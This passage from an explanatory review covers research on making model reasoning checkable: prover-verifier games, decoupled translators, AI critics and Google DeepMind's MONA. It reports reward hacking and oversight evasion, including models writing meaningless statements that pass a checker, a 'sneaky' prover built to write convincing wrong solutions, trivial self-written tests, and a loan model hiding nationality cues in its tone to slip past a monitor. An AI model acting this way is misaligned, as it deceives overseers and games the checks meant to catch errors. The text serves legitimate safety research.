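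Formal checking removes the error that step graders are most prone to, but it doesn't establish that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In Anwar and colleagues' translation task, when the checker tested only whether a translation followed the rules of the language, models learned to write meaningless statements that passed. Formal checking also doesn't test whether a proof uses the method an examiner had in mind. It would accept the search for six primes, which seems right if the aim is sound reasoning.

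The drawback is that a person or a model has to write out every claim in far more detail than a human reader would need. Many claims can't be written that way. No program can derive whether a 53-year-old man should have a PSA test, because the answer depends on uncertain evidence and on what he cares about.

A developer can get some of the same certainty with less work by inventing problems whose logic she already knows. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) generated chains of facts, such as the prices of dishes at different restaurants, and removed one link from half of them. The right response to a broken chain is "Unknown", so a model that makes up the missing step gets the answer wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the answers worked poorly, because when every attempt at a problem failed, all the attempts got the same score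 and the model had no better one to learn from. Adding one correct worked solution to each group of attempts made training more stable and the models more accurate. But the puzzles are artificial, and success on them may not carry over to questions where the missing link is harder to define.

### Solutions that a smaller model can check

When no program can check a model's reasoning, a developer can train the model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics.

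Kirchner and colleagues first rewarded a model only for right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later, the solutions became largely unintelligible. The researchers then asked people to judge within 45 seconds whether a solution was correct. People became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. Wen and colleagues had found almost the opposite, that rewarding correct output made a model's mistakes less likely to fool people. The difference may come from how far the training went. Kirchner and colleagues say they could have stopped earlier and kept a less accurate but more readable model.

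Their alternative pairs a large prover with a much smaller verifier. Training goes in rounds, each with two stages:

1. The researchers train a fresh verifier on solutions whose answers they know to be right or wrong, so that it learns to score right ones higher. After the first round, these include solutions by earlier provers.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

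The next verifier learns from the sneaky solutions that fooled the last one. Each round starts from the same initial models, so only the verifier's training examples change. The verifier resembles an audience that keeps learning new objections, though the prover faces a fixed audience within each round.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch of solutions. An answer suits the role if it is right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky one. The reward is

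$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer doesn't suit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

If the helpful prover writes a correct solution that scores 0.3 below the average, it earns −1, which is less than the −0.5 it earns for a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above the average. The reward favours being convincing over being correct, and it penalises a correct solution that the verifier doesn't recognise.

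Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because it worked better in practice than one that put correctness first. Under the other rule, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles. A verifier could then tell from the style which role had written a solution, without checking the mathematics, and the researchers think this is why it learned less about correctness. A grader that responds to style has the same problem, except that here the training created the misleading clue.

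With the chosen rule, the helpful prover grew more accurate over the rounds, and people found its solutions easier to judge. By the end, they were about as easy to check as the initial model's, and many more of them were right. But the prover solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The human evidence is fairly good by the standards of this field, with about 16,000 judgements from 75 people.

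The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one late example, Tom and Jerry have 1,150 square feet to paint and a gallon covers 400. The solution adds up the rooms correctly and explains sensibly why they have to round up to a whole gallon, but it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. People seemed to get worse at spotting such flaws as the rounds went on, but this comes from a pilot with ten people, which the researchers call potentially flawed. The participants saw the solutions from earlier rounds first, so they may have been tired by the end.

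Verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size gave similar results. One ten times smaller than the smallest of these led to gibberish, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The researchers suspect the large verifier didn't improve because a prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, but they can't rule out badly chosen settings. For people, a better-informed audience is generally better, so the comparison between people and AI may fail here.

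The method removes solutions that nobody can follow and makes the verifier harder to fool. It doesn't remove flaws that still lead to a right answer, because the verifier learns from answers, not steps. The solution that crossed out the 6s would count as correct. The method also needs problems with known answers, lowers accuracy somewhat, and requires training a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes.

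### Explaining after solving

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the legibility tax may arise because the same chain of thought has to both help the model find the answer and persuade a checker. One model could instead reason in any form, and a second could rewrite the result as a clear justification. This would also avoid putting pressure on the chain of thought, which they fear might teach a model to hide its intentions.

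*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this proposal. A solver, which stays unchanged, produces a solution. A translator then rewrites the solution into a form that a verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer, so accuracy can't fall. Researchers still need to test whether people find the translations easier to judge.

Like the students who had to mark their position before writing down their thoughts, the translator starts from a fixed answer and has to justify it. If the solver's answer is wrong, the verifier should reject the translation, but this safeguard works only if the verifier is hard to fool.

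A separate explanation also can't show how the solver reached its answer. It only has to give the same final answer as the original, so a translator could replace a guess with a valid proof. This is fine for a mathematician who wants to know whether the answer is true, but it would be useless to a developer who reads the chain of thought to find out whether a model is cheating. She would still need the original reasoning. The main extra requirement is the compute to run a second model.

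### Helping the people who grade

Another way to make an audience better informed is to give it a critic, a model that points out possible flaws. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critics at OpenAI to find problems in code. On code with errors that models had made naturally, people preferred the critics' comments to human reviewers' in 63 percent of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Those ratings had presumably rewarded reasoning that only looked right. Recchia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques.

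AI critics reduce the number of errors that a hurried grader overlooks, such as those in the programs from Wen and colleagues' study that passed every test people thought of. But a critic sometimes reports bugs that don't exist, and a person may believe it. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

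A critic may also learn to please its own graders. McAleese and colleagues trained their critics with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so people's approval shaped the critiques. A comment about a missing input check is easy to understand and sounds responsible, so it might score better than a correct comment about a subtle timing error. People's preference for the critics' comments doesn't by itself rule this out.

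Recchia and colleagues raise a related concern. Researchers studying how to help judges usually count how often a judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution, but seldom check whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found the real flaw. Someone who rejects the paint calculation because it is wordy reaches the right verdict, but for a reason that won't help them judge the next solution.

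### Rewarding a plan before anyone sees the result

All these methods except the changed instructions use known answers, checks by a program or human ratings of finished work. *The spectrum* proposed rewarding a model for plans that a supervisor approves in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts what a model does at step $i$ to raise the total of all the rewards from then on:

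$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

MONA rewards each step with only $r_i + a_i$, where $a_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer estimates this without seeing what happens next, so the model gets no extra reward when a plan succeeds in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It was rewarded first for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and then for passing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that easy and thorough tests both earn 1.0, and that the program then passes 95 percent of the easy tests or 60 percent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests by 1.95 to 1.60. MONA counts only the first reward when training the model to write tests, so it favours neither kind.

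That is roughly what happened. The model with ordinary training learned to write trivial tests, and its reward rose while its programs did badly on good tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, and they think this subtly affected the training.

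In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it wrote that she had very little disposable income, which needed careful consideration. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality.

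The monitor probably didn't cause this hidden signalling. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the model still left nationality out and signalled it through tone. It had tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that later rewards can lead a model to send itself hidden messages than that penalties can teach it to hide them.

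The estimates have to be independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by giving each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and scoring its decision, the hidden signals came back. A well-informed overseer could also bring them back if she set up a prediction market on each application. Traders might notice the signal, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price, and she would approve the application without knowing why it looked so good.

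MONA removes cheating that needs several steps to work, but it doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that just returns the answers its tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the model still has a reason to make a step look good to the overseer. They add that letting the model explain its action before the overseer scores it can make cheating within a step more likely.

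A model trained this way also can't learn good moves that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a model trained with MONA would struggle to find such a move. They don't recommend the method for current systems and see it as preparation for models whose plans people can no longer evaluate.
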